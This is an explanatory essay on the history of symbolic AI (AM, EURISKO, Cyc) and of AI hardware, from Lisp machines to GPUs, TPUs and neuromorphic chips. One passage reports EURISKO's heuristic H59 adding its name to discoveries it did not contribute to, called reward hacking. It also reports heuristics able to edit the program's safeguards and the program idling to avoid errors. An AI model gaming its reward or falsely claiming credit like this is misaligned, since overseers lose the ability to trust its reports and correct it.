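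One heuristic is that if a condition is rarely true, a looser version may be more interesting. Two sets are rarely equal, so AM could loosen "the same set" to "the same length", which is the beginning of counting. In this way it reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM did not identify any of these as famous. Lenat read its output during the run and named the primes when he recognised them.

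AM eventually ran short of interesting things to do and fell back on elementary arithmetic. Lenat's explanation rests on a count. Each discovery used about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. If H is the number of heuristics and D the number of discoveries, counting the contributions both ways gives

24 × D = 24 × H, so D = H

A program with a few hundred heuristics should therefore make a few hundred discoveries and stop. AM could not write new heuristics, and they were hard to generate in Lisp, its programming language. A small random change to a short Lisp function often gives another sensible mathematical function, but a small change to a heuristic written in Lisp usually gives nonsense.

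This diagnosis is hard to check. Critics pointed out in 1984 that the published description of AM left important heuristics vague, and Lenat had not released the code. In *Cyc*, an April 2025 history of Lenat's work, Liu adds that nobody tested which parts of AM were responsible for its results. Lenat also conceded that the code for simple-looking notions such as "similar to" contained a lot of mathematical knowledge.

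In EURISKO, Lenat's next program, heuristics could create, alter or delete other heuristics. To allow this, the program stored each one as a structured object with separate entries for its conditions, actions, past record and worth, in a language designed so that small changes would often make sense. When a heuristic did well, the heuristics credited with creating it gained worth too, and EURISKO used the most valuable ones more often.

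EURISKO's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of a war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Most entrants built about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. The design followed one of the program's own heuristics, that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. In a typical round EURISKO lost 15 ships and destroyed 5, so an opponent with 20 would have had none left after four rounds, while EURISKO still had 36. It won again in 1982 under changed rules. But Lenat had inspected the results every morning, deleting bad heuristics and adding others, and gave himself 60 percent of the credit. The runner-up in 1981, a human player, had arrived at a similar fleet, which suggests that the rules had a large loophole.

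EURISKO also found a loophole in its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth. Lenat read the rule and could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. Researchers now call this reward hacking. Heuristics could modify any of EURISKO's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat finally placed a small part of the program where the rest could not change it.

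On other nights EURISKO assigned as high a value to making no errors as to making discoveries, and so did nothing until morning. Lenat prevented that with another rule that the program couldn't edit. Both faults arose in a fully symbolic system in which every rule could be inspected. The text of H59 showed Lenat where to look, but he understood the rule only by watching it run.

EURISKO also ran out of discoveries. Each of its heuristics for making heuristics was useful about a dozen times, and adding another layer above them would only have delayed the problem. Lenat concluded that people avoid it because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge. A doctor needs to know something about war, for instance, to think of an infection as an enemy to surround.

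### Cyc: the plan and the design

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common-sense knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) argues that a program that could read would not need people to type in facts, but that reading already takes common sense. "The box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box" use "pen" in different senses, and readers tell them apart because they know how big boxes and pens are. Learning has the same difficulty, because it happens at the edge of what the learner already knows. Lenat's solution was to write roughly a million axioms by hand and then, from the mid-1990s, have the system gather the rest by reading and machine learning.

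Cyc's axioms were facts too obvious for an encyclopedia to mention: people have to be awake to eat, nobody remembers events that haven't happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By 1995 the team had entered roughly a million axioms, using about 100,000 concepts. This took about 100 person-years, or about 12 minutes per axiom at 2,000 working hours a year.

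General statements reduced the number of facts the Cyc team had to write. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, which form about a million pairs. Instead of writing a statement for each pair, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", the team wrote once that two occupations are more or less separate unless one is a kind of the other. They then needed only about a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors".

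Most of Cyc's axioms have exceptions. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, yet a heart surgeon sees hearts and nobody sees anything in total darkness. Cyc at first kept all of its assertions in one pool, with as many of the exceptions as possible written into each. Lenat's team later placed each assertion in one or more contexts, also called microtheories, each with its own set of assumptions. One context assumes there is enough light and everyone is awake and healthy. When the system carries an assertion into another context, it must also bring any assumptions that the two don't share. Contexts also let Cyc hold a vampire story and a biology lesson without contradiction. But Liu reports that by 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and that a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

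Within a context, most assertions are true by default. Cyc originally attached a numerical certainty factor to each, as MYCIN did. Lenat dropped the numbers because nobody knew the real probabilities. Builders of expert systems ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule outrank another. Dozens of people could not do this consistently across hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead records that one assertion is less likely than another. To answer a question, it collects the arguments for and against each possible answer and compares them.

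Lenat also gave up complete inference. Simple record-like structures could not express "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or what one government believes another wants, so the team moved to first-order logic with extensions for beliefs, contexts and statements about other statements. Inference is usually slower in a more expressive language, and a general theorem prover was far too slow on a knowledge base of this size.

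Specialised modules did most of Cyc's reasoning, each quick at one kind of problem. One might handle categories that exclude each other. Given that nothing is both a plant and an animal, and that an oak is a plant, it concludes without a general search that an oak is not an animal. The modules post partial results in a shared workspace, where other modules can use them. Cyc had two modules in 1986, about 20 in 1990 and later about 1,100. When a module failed on a problem, the developers often asked someone how they would solve it and added the answer as new assertions or a new module. This was XCON's interview-and-repair loop, applied to the reasoning methods as well as to the facts. By 2007 the developers had found that Cyc ran faster without its most general reasoner, and in 2010 they switched that reasoner off permanently.

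### What Cyc cost, and what came of it

Liu puts Cyc's total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or roughly $7 and 8 minutes of work per assertion. This average overstates the cost of entering a fact, since the money also paid for reasoning modules and customers' projects. The cost also changed over time. Liu finds that new assertions cost about one-seventh as much after 2015, perhaps because the existing knowledge helped, or perhaps because companies' business rules are easier to write down than common sense.

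The forecasts went less well than the typing:

| When | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 for Cyc to start learning by reading | In 1995 Lenat still saw this as approaching, with high hopes for the next ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, most of them from volunteers on the internet | About 15 million by 2015 |
| 2001 | By about 2011, Cyc would know all that people know and need experiments to learn more | People still checked each new axiom by hand in 2023 |

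Lenat declared Cyc more or less finished in 2016 and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a heart operation, and the system was meant to return suitable patients with the reasoning behind each choice. Lenat later said that the work needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions used to answer the doctors' questions were already in Cyc. If that is right, it is the best evidence that general knowledge carries over from one job to the next, which is what Cyc was for. But the figure is Lenat's own, and it doesn't show how well a purpose-built system would have done.

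Liu calls Cyc a failure. Its known commercial uses were ordinary expert-system and database work that IBM or Oracle also sold, and it never competed on public benchmarks. Some former employees said that managers mistook programmers' hand-coded solutions for the product of general reasoning. Other observers found Cyc hard to judge. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc off the shelf, but argues that machines still have to represent common sense and reason about it somehow.

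Liu's verdict is hard to dispute by Lenat's own standard, which was a system that learns for itself. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to develop Cyc, survived for decades on paying customers. Few expert-system firms managed that, but it was never the aim. In 1995 Lenat had left open whether applications needed Cyc or could manage with something simpler: "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." Cycorp published too little for outsiders to answer the question.

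The failure has at least two possible explanations. Cyc may have needed still more knowledge to reach the threshold in Lenat's theory, or it may have lacked a reliable way to turn English into logic. The second explanation fits the record better, because Cyc grew to thirty times its original target of a million axioms and still translated ordinary sentences poorly. In a 2006 test of a method that parsed sentences and then used Cyc to check the results, human reviewers judged only about half of the output correct.

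### Language models as authors

Large language models have made that translation much easier, and s(CASP) already relies on one to do it. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed combining the two kinds of system. According to Liu, they thought chatbots often understood English better than Cyc did. A model can also write down a rule that nobody has put into words for it. Putting rules into words was the slowest part of interviewing an expert.

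A wrong entry can look exactly like a right one. Lenat and Marcus tell of a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer. It gave a reference with a real journal and authors who had published there, but the article did not exist. In a knowledge base, that reference would have looked like a record of where the fact came from. In another test, ChatGPT answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. An inference engine with a few rules about death would catch this contradiction but not the invented article, because logic alone can't rule out a plausible journal reference.

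Those were the models of 2023, and later ones are far more capable, but even a low error rate matters at this scale. If a model rewrote Cyc's 30 million assertions and got 2 percent of them wrong, the knowledge base would contain 600,000 false statements, and the inference engine would combine them with true ones to reach more false conclusions. If a person needed one minute to check each assertion, checking them all would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years. That is a large saving, at an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc, but the checkers would need to know the subject as well as the experts the model had replaced. In a field that changed as fast as DEC's catalogue, half of the entries would need checking again within a year.

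## Digital computers built for symbols and for matrix arithmetic

Supplying the knowledge took the most effort in building an expert system, but the program also had to run fast enough to use, and a MYCIN session on a crowded computer could last an hour. From the mid-1970s, engineers designed computers specially for symbolic programs. Manufacturers sold thousands of them in the 1980s, but most of those firms had failed by the early 1990s. Neural networks later ran on chips designed for computer graphics, and engineers then designed chips specifically for neural networks. These chips now run nearly all frontier AI.

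### How symbolic programs use a processor

Researchers wrote most AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s in Lisp, a programming language that stores nearly everything as lists. Lisp stores the fact "organism 1, stain, gram-negative" as a chain of three cells in memory. Each cell holds two pointers, or memory addresses, one for its item and one for the next cell. To reach the third item, the processor has to fetch the cells in order, because each cell's address is stored in the cell before it. If each fetch takes 100 nanoseconds, which is typical of main memory today, a processor following one long chain can take at most 10 million steps a second, however fast its arithmetic.

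A Lisp variable can hold a number, a list or anything else, so the program has to check the types of two values before it adds them. On an ordinary processor those checks take extra instructions.

Logic programs add unification, which finds values for variables that make two expressions identical. To unify "x grew in culture 1" with "*E. coli* grew in y", the program sets x to *E. coli* and y to culture 1. If x already points to another variable, the program must first follow the pointers until it finds a value, a step called dereferencing.

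Lisp and logic programs also constantly create and abandon temporary lists. The system must find the cells that no pointer leads to any more and make them available again, a process called garbage collection. Early garbage collectors stopped the whole program while they worked.

### Lisp machines

Symbolics, which researchers from MIT's AI laboratory helped found in 1980, became the best-known maker of Lisp machines. *Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) describes the company's 3600 family, in which each 36-bit word of memory included a tag that recorded the type of its contents. For an addition, the arithmetic unit computed the sum as if both values were small integers, while other circuits checked the tags. If the check failed, the machine ignored that sum and treated the values according to their real types. Checking therefore took no extra time. The tags added about 10 percent to the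 size of main memory.

Two more bits in each word showed whether the next item of a list was in the following word. If it was, the machine needed no pointer to it, and a two-item list took up two words instead of four. The hardware also helped with garbage collection. Moon's *Garbage collection in a large LISP system* explains that the obvious methods worked badly once a program was too big for main memory and was kept partly on disk. The 3600 reclaimed memory a little at a time and concentrated on recently created, short-lived objects, which were the most likely to be reclaimable.

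Moon compared one model, the 3640, with two conventional machines, adjusting the times as if all three had the same clock cycle. On a numerical Fortran test, DEC's VAX 11/780 was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640. On a Lisp test, the 3640 was between 1.75 and 3.9 times as fast as the VAX, depending on which version of Lisp the VAX ran, and 2.1 times as fast as Motorola's 68020 processor. Both conventional machines ran with error checks off, while the 3640 ran with full checking. Moon considered the checks essential because large, experimental programs are never free of bugs, and a program that stops with a clear error is safer than one that returns a wrong answer.

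However, the actual 68020 had a clock 1.6 times as fast as the one in the adjusted comparison, which reduces the 3640's lead from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.3. Moon admitted that conventional hardware would always be a couple of years ahead in clock speed and price because it had a larger market.

Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report in *Symbolics, Inc* that a Lisp machine cost about $100,000 and that manufacturers had installed about 7,000 in total by 1988. Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Revenue from training, consulting and other services doubled to $25.5 million, offsetting less than a third of the decline.

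Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics' management. The company built its own monitors, had no agreed purpose and wouldn't sell its admired software without the hardware. Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, agrees with much of this in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* but gives more weight to outside changes. He recalls that new compilers made Lisp run well enough on ordinary workstations, which used ever cheaper processors from Intel and Motorola and could share a growing stock of Unix software. Only one outside company ever sold an application that ran solely on Symbolics machines. Interest in expert systems also collapsed around 1988, and the US defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for many of the machines, cut its funding.

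Better management might have turned Symbolics into a software company, but it could hardly have saved the hardware, since several competitors with different managers failed too. Withington (1991), in *The Lisp Machine*, written at Symbolics, also cites the move towards standard systems and the progress of processors with simpler instruction sets.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build parallel computers for logic programming. Typical workstations of the time performed about 100,000 logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. The project aimed for at least 100 million. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and its staff at around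 100 young engineers.

The project's institute, ICOT, designed a logic language called KL1 and five models of parallel inference machine to run it. The processors had data tags, much like those of a Lisp machine, and a special instruction for dereferencing. *What is PIM?*, an ICOT overview, puts each processor's speed at 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second on a simple list-joining program and estimates 250 million steps per second for a full machine of 512 processors. *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, also from ICOT, claims the most powerful symbol processing in the world.

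Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, says that ICOT's theorem prover solved an open problem in three hours on 256 processors, and that one processor would have needed a month. The month is probably a calculation rather than a measurement, since 3 × 256 hours is exactly 32 days and real programs seldom divide their work perfectly. Even so, the speed-up must have been large. A search can often split into branches that different processors explore separately, so symbolic reasoning doesn't always have to follow one chain at a time.

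The project therefore met its speed target, but few people outside it used the machines. Feigenbaum and others later reported a measured speed of 150 million inferences per second, and said that the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The Japanese manufacturers who owned ICOT became disenchanted. In *Parallel Basic Software*, Chikayama (1994) lists obstacles to wider use, including expensive hardware, an unfamiliar operating system and the lack of any high-level language except KL1.

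ICOT then wrote KLIC, a new version of KL1 that translated programs into C, which has compilers for almost any computer. Chikayama's team tried KLIC on one processor of the parallel inference machine, where only the original version could use the special hardware. To their surprise, the two ran at about the same speed on average. The comparison slightly favors KLIC, because the original had extra machinery for parallel work. The original also used 64-bit pointers where KLIC used 32-bit ones, so less of its data fitted in fast memory. Still, the result is strong evidence that a good compiler could replace most of the special circuits, at least in a single processor.

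The economics still favoured the ordinary processor. Stickel observed that a specialised processor has to recover its development cost from a small market, while a mass-market one earns enough to fund further improvements, even at tasks that suit it badly. If either kind costs $50 million to design, the design cost per machine is more than $7,000 when 7,000 are sold and $50 when a million are sold. The mass-market firm can then pay for its next design sooner, and the specialised processor soon loses an advantage of a factor of 1.3 or even 2.

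### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine at MIT in the early 1980s to search semantic networks, which are knowledge bases that store concepts as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. He drew on Scott Fahlman's earlier proposal to give each node its own simple processor.

Suppose a doctor wants to know which organisms are gram-negative and live in the gut. An ordinary computer goes through a list of gram-negative organisms and looks up each one in a list of gut organisms. In Fahlman's scheme, the "gram-negative" node sends a marker to all the nodes linked to it, and the "lives in the gut" node sends a different marker to all of its linked nodes. Every node that receives both markers, including those for *E. coli* and *Bacteroides*, is an answer. The search takes about as long as it takes a marker to travel along the links, so adding more organisms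 barely slows it down.

The first Connection Machine, in the mid-1980s, had 65,536 processors, each of which handled one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, found that its customers mostly wanted to do numerical work such as simulating fluids, and the second model added chips for floating-point arithmetic. In 1987 Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg trained a neural network on the machine by assigning separate processors to its neurons and its weights. The machine had been designed for explicit knowledge, but it suited arithmetic on many numbers at once. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994.

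### One layer of a neural network

A neural network requires very different work from its hardware. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a plausible size for part of a language model, has about 16.8 million weights (4,096 × 4,096). At two bytes each, they fill about 34 megabytes. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the layer performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 34 million operations.

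The chip performs the same multiplications in the same order for every token, regardless of the data. It needs no type checks, and the location of each weight is fixed in advance. Thousands of multipliers can work at once, but the chip has to read 34 megabytes to do 34 million operations, which is only one operation per byte.

If the chip processes 256 tokens together, it can read each weight once and use it 256 times. The work grows to about 8.6 billion operations while the weights still take up 34 megabytes, which gives about 256 operations per byte. (The inputs and outputs add roughly 4 megabytes, so a stricter count is about 228.)

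Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity, I, and use it to calculate the highest speed a chip can reach:

speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed and B is the number of bytes it can read from memory per second. When I is below P / B, the multipliers spend part of their time waiting for data. The table gives the manufacturers' peak figures for three chips, using 16-bit numbers. (The A100's 312 trillion is for its matrix circuits, which are far faster than the general-purpose 32-bit arithmetic behind the 19.5 trillion quoted earlier.)

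| Chip | P, operations per second | B, bytes per second | P / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 156 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 trillion | 8.0 trillion | 281 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | 2,307 trillion | 7.4 trillion | 312 |

Ironwood can perform at most 7.4 trillion operations per second when processing a single token, about 0.3 percent of its peak. With a batch of 256, the limit rises to about 1,900 trillion, or 82 percent of peak. Between the A100 and the B200, arithmetic became seven times as fast but memory only four times as fast, a widening gap known as the memory wall.

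### Energy and the cost of each new word

Moving data also uses more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while one arithmetic operation takes a few. At those rates, fetching the layer's weights takes 5 to 11 millijoules. If an operation uses 4 picojoules, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.13 millijoules, so fetching uses at least 40 times as much energy. For a batch of 256, the arithmetic takes 34 millijoules, more than the fetching. These figures are for a manufacturing process from around 2008. Both energies have fallen since, but Patel and Singh say that the energy of moving data has not fallen as fast as that of computing. This imbalance is why designers build chips that compute inside the memory.

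A chatbot reads the whole prompt at once, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens uses each weight 2,000 times, and the speed of arithmetic limits it. It then writes its answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each token, so the speed of reading them becomes the limit. Companies therefore serve many users together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user.

Batching works less well for the model's memory of each conversation. A language model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, called the key-value cache, and reads all of them before it writes the next token. No two users share a cache. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes for a 4,000-token conversation, while the weights take up 140 gigabytes. With 256 conversations of that length, the caches would total more than 330 gigabytes, over twice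 the size of the weights.

One remedy is to store numbers in fewer bits. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen shrinks the example layer from 34 megabytes to about 8. Chip designers have taken this approach. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin, the successor to the B200's generation, with up to 50,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 22 trillion bytes per second. That makes P / B about 2,270. Each byte now holds two weights and supports four operations per token, so Rubin needs roughly 570 tokens in a batch to keep its multipliers busy.

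### GPUs and the TPU

A game calculates the colour of millions of pixels by the same formula, many times a second. GPUs do this with large groups of arithmetic units that carry out one instruction on different data. When one group is waiting for memory, the chip switches to another that has its data ready. Matrix multiplication suits this design. The program cuts the matrices into tiles, copies a tile of weights and a tile of inputs into small, fast memory on the chip, and uses each number many times before fetching the next tiles. Recent GPUs also have circuits that multiply whole tiles in one instruction.

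The TPU, which Google began using in its data centres in 2015, was designed for neural networks. Its core is a systolic array, named after the heart's regular pumping. In the first TPU, this was a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each containing a multiplier and one weight. An input enters at the left and moves one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. Finished sums come out at the bottom.

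The array fetches each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications, without storing the partial sums in between. With 65,536 cells each performing two operations per clock cycle, at 700 million cycles per second, the first TPU could perform 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The example layer would fill the grid 256 times. For a single token, the TPU would load 65,536 weights each time, use each weight once and then replace them all. A systolic array greatly reduces traffic within the chip, but it still needs a batch to use each weight more than once per load.

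GPUs still dominate despite competition from the TPU, Amazon's Trainium3 and several start-ups. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs account for about 80 percent of AI accelerator revenue. They conclude that specialised chips do better for large, stable workloads, while GPUs remain the flexible default.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea in AI can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the methods for training deep networks by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks gained wide acceptance only after about 2010. Hooker attributes much of the delay to general-purpose processors, which moved data through one narrow channel to memory and handled large matrix multiplications badly. Symbolic programs ran acceptably on those processors, and researchers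 could write them in Lisp and Prolog, while neural networks had no comparable language until the 1990s.

GPUs then turned out to suit neural networks, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. Hooker's most striking evidence is that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, while a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The second figure seems to describe a single server, since the 2013 team, led by Adam Coates, reported using three servers with four GPUs each. Using twelve GPUs instead of 16,000 cores is still an enormous reduction in hardware, though some of it came from better software.

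That comparison shows that GPUs made large networks affordable, but networks had also lacked training data and effective training methods. AlexNet, the image classifier that won much of the field over to neural networks in 2012, learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection that did not exist before 2009. It also used newer techniques, including a simpler formula for each neuron's output that made deep networks faster to train.

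Hooker's argument fits the history of symbolic AI less well. If suitable hardware determines which ideas succeed, Lisp machines and the parallel inference machines should have helped symbolic AI more than they did. A defender could reply that those machines had an advantage of perhaps a factor of two over an ordinary processor, whereas GPUs gave networks a far larger one. But XCON and Cyc had plenty of computing power for most of what they did, and a processor ten times as fast would not have shortened the interviews with DEC's engineers.

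Hooker also writes that most special AI hardware of the 1980s and early 1990s favoured logic programming, and lists four examples. Japan's Fifth Generation machines fit this description. The Connection Machine's origins fit it too, though the machine also ran neural networks. The Ring Array Processor doesn't fit. In *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*, Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues write that they built it "with ANN algorithms in mind" (ANN stands for artificial neural network). They used it to train networks for speech recognition.

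Each board of the Ring Array Processor had four signal-processing chips and a peak speed of 128 million operations per second, compared with about 2 million for a good workstation. The chips passed data around a ring, so each had to hold only part of the weight matrix. Kohn and colleagues tested systems of up to 40 chips and completed training studies that would have taken a workstation more than a century. In the early 1990s, the company Adaptive Solutions promoted a chip for image and speech processing that could also run neural-network classifiers.

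Neural networks had hardware of their own twenty years before they prevailed over knowledge-based systems, which weakens the claim that they were held back by the lack of the right kind of machine. They may still have been held back by a lack of speed. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs with a combined peak of about 3.2 trillion operations per second. A ten-board Ring Array Processor had a peak of 1.28 billion, so at the same efficiency it would have needed nearly 40 years to do the same training.

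Hooker is probably right that hardware delayed neural networks. The evidence that symbolic AI would have done as well with equal luck in hardware is much weaker. Hooker acknowledges that such claims are hard to test, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed on different chips.

The argument is more convincing about the choice between neural designs. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, which researchers found difficult to train on chips specialised for standard networks. Language models face the same pressure. In the original design, each of a layer's many "attention heads" stored its own keys and values for every token. Most newer models share keys and values among groups of heads or compress them, which reduces memory traffic but can slightly reduce quality. Patel and Singh attribute this sequence of designs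 to hardware.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe two views of the hardware lottery on the blog Computer Architecture Today. One is that the lottery is over, because matrix-based networks won by continuing to improve with more computation, and a common platform lets new ideas compete on equal terms. The other is that a common platform hides the lottery, because a method that runs slowly on it goes unused, and so no one builds chips for that method. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg favour making accelerators more programmable, as Nvidia did when it opened its graphics chips to other kinds of calculation. That seems sensible, since a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, by Hooker's figures, and few untested ideas can attract that much money.

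### Accelerators for neurosymbolic systems

Systems that combine a neural network with symbolic reasoning run both kinds of work on the same chip. In 2024, Zishen Wan and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology measured how several of these systems ran on GPUs. One was IBM's neuro-vector-symbolic architecture, which solves visual puzzles where one panel is missing from a grid of shapes that follows hidden rules. A neural network identifies the shapes. The symbolic part then works out the rules, such as "each row has one more triangle", and derives the missing panel.

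The symbolic part took about nine-tenths of the running time but did only about a fifth of the arithmetic. During its main operations, the GPU's arithmetic units were less than 10 percent busy, while the connection to memory was close to its limit. The neural part showed the reverse. The symbolic steps had a low arithmetic intensity, and batching couldn't raise it because they used each piece of data only once or twice.

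This result applies to one style of symbolic reasoning. IBM's system represents each symbol as a long list of numbers and combines symbols by arithmetic, so it never follows pointers as a Lisp program does. Programs that search through logical formulas branch irregularly and access scattered memory locations, which GPUs also handle badly. A GPU's poor performance on the symbolic part doesn't mean that part inherently needs a lot of computation. In many combined systems, an ordinary CPU can run a rule engine or a proof checker while the GPU runs the network.

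Wan's group has since designed accelerators for both styles. CogSys (2025) has an array of cells that can switch between matrix multiplication and the vector operations of systems like IBM's. The group estimates that CogSys would run such systems more than 75 times as fast as a TPU-like array, with less than 5 percent more chip area, and would solve a puzzle in 0.3 seconds on about 1.5 watts. REASON (2026) handles logical and probabilistic inference with circuits arranged as trees, and the group reports that it runs 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and low-power GPUs. These figures come from detailed designs and simulations, not from chips on sale, and the group chose the workloads.

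Stickel's warning about small markets applies to these designs as much as it did to the parallel inference machines. REASON partly addresses the problem by attaching its circuits to a GPU as a co-processor. Sales in the GPU's much larger market would then pay for most of the chip, and the symbolic circuits would only have to be useful enough to justify the small area they occupy.

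## Neuromorphic and analog chips

A GPU generating text for a single user spends most of its time and energy fetching weights from memory. Neuromorphic and analog chips keep the weights beside the circuits that use them. Spiking neuromorphic chips are also designed to use only some of the weights at each moment, while analog chips multiply inside the memory. Both designs have saved a lot of energy on some small tasks. On more demanding tasks, GPUs have often matched or beaten them, and developers still train frontier models on digital accelerators.

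### A neuron that leaks

Most spiking chips use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds a single number, the membrane potential V, which stands for the voltage across a real neuron's membrane. At each time step the chip computes

V(t) = λ × V(t−1) + I(t)

Here I(t) is the weighted sum of the spikes that have just arrived, and the leak factor λ is the share of the old potential that survives. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V returns to zero. With a leak factor of 0.9, an input of 0.3 per step and a threshold of 1, the neuron fires on the fourth step:

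| Step | Left from the step before | After adding 0.3 | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | no |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.570 | no |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.813 | no |
| 4 | 0.732 | 1.032 | yes; V returns to 0 |

The cycle then repeats. With an input of 0.6, the neuron fires on every second step. If the input is below 0.1, it never fires, because V levels off at ten times the input, which is less than 1.

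The leak also makes timing matter. Two spikes that each add 0.6 to V make the neuron fire if they arrive no more than three steps apart. If they arrive four steps apart, too much of the first has leaked away, and V reaches only 0.99.

### When silence saves energy

While a neuron is silent, the chip doesn't have to fetch its outgoing weights or update the neurons it connects to. Yousefzadeh (2025) writes in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* that 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. A chip with the same pattern of activity would skip at least nine-tenths of this work at each step. Each spike counts as 1, so the receiving neuron just adds the weight and needs no multiplier.

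One drawback of spiking networks is that they usually need several time steps to produce an answer. In the common scheme, a neuron represents a graded value by the number of spikes it fires within a window of T steps. In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared such networks with ordinary networks that have the same structure but send each value once, as a short binary number.

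A spiking neuron with 4,096 inputs, a five-step window (T = 5) and a spike rate of 10 percent receives about 2,048 spikes (4,096 × 5 × 0.1). The chip therefore fetches about 2,048 weights, half as many as for an equivalent conventional neuron that uses every input. But each spike travels as a small packet with its own address. Yan and colleagues estimate, based on Intel's first Loihi chip, that moving a spike takes 3 picojoules, compared with 0.25 picojoules per bit for a steady stream of data. Moving the spikes then takes about 6,100 picojoules, while moving the conventional neuron's 4,096 three-bit inputs takes about 3,100. The conventional neuron can also skip inputs that are zero. In their full model, the spiking network uses less energy than the conventional one at T = 5 only if its spike rate is below about 5.7 percent.

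A longer window improves accuracy but raises the energy. Yan and colleagues' results for VGG16, an image classifier, on small photographs in ten classes show the conflict:

| Steps (T) | Accuracy of spiking network | Spike rate | Energy compared with ordinary twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 times |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 times |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 times |

The spike rates are measured, but the energy figures come from the model and could change with a different chip. *Sustainable AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It finds that spiking networks use less energy than a basic implementation of an ordinary network below about 0.4 spikes per connection, but use less than an optimised one only with short time windows and very few spikes.

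A chip uses some power even when idle. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) report in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* that SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, draws 235 milliwatts with all its cores asleep and 425 milliwatts with all of them running a standard processor benchmark at the same voltage. Sleep therefore saves less than half the power, while switching the cores off completely reduces the total to 75 milliwatts.

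### Multiplying with a grid of wires

An analog chip stores weights in a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. With voltages on the rows as inputs and the cells' conductances as weights, the total current in each column is a weighted sum. Here is a grid of two by two, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamps (µA):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
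|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 µS | 30 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 40 µS | 20 µS |
| Total current | 2 + 4 = 6 µA | 6 + 2 = 8 µA |

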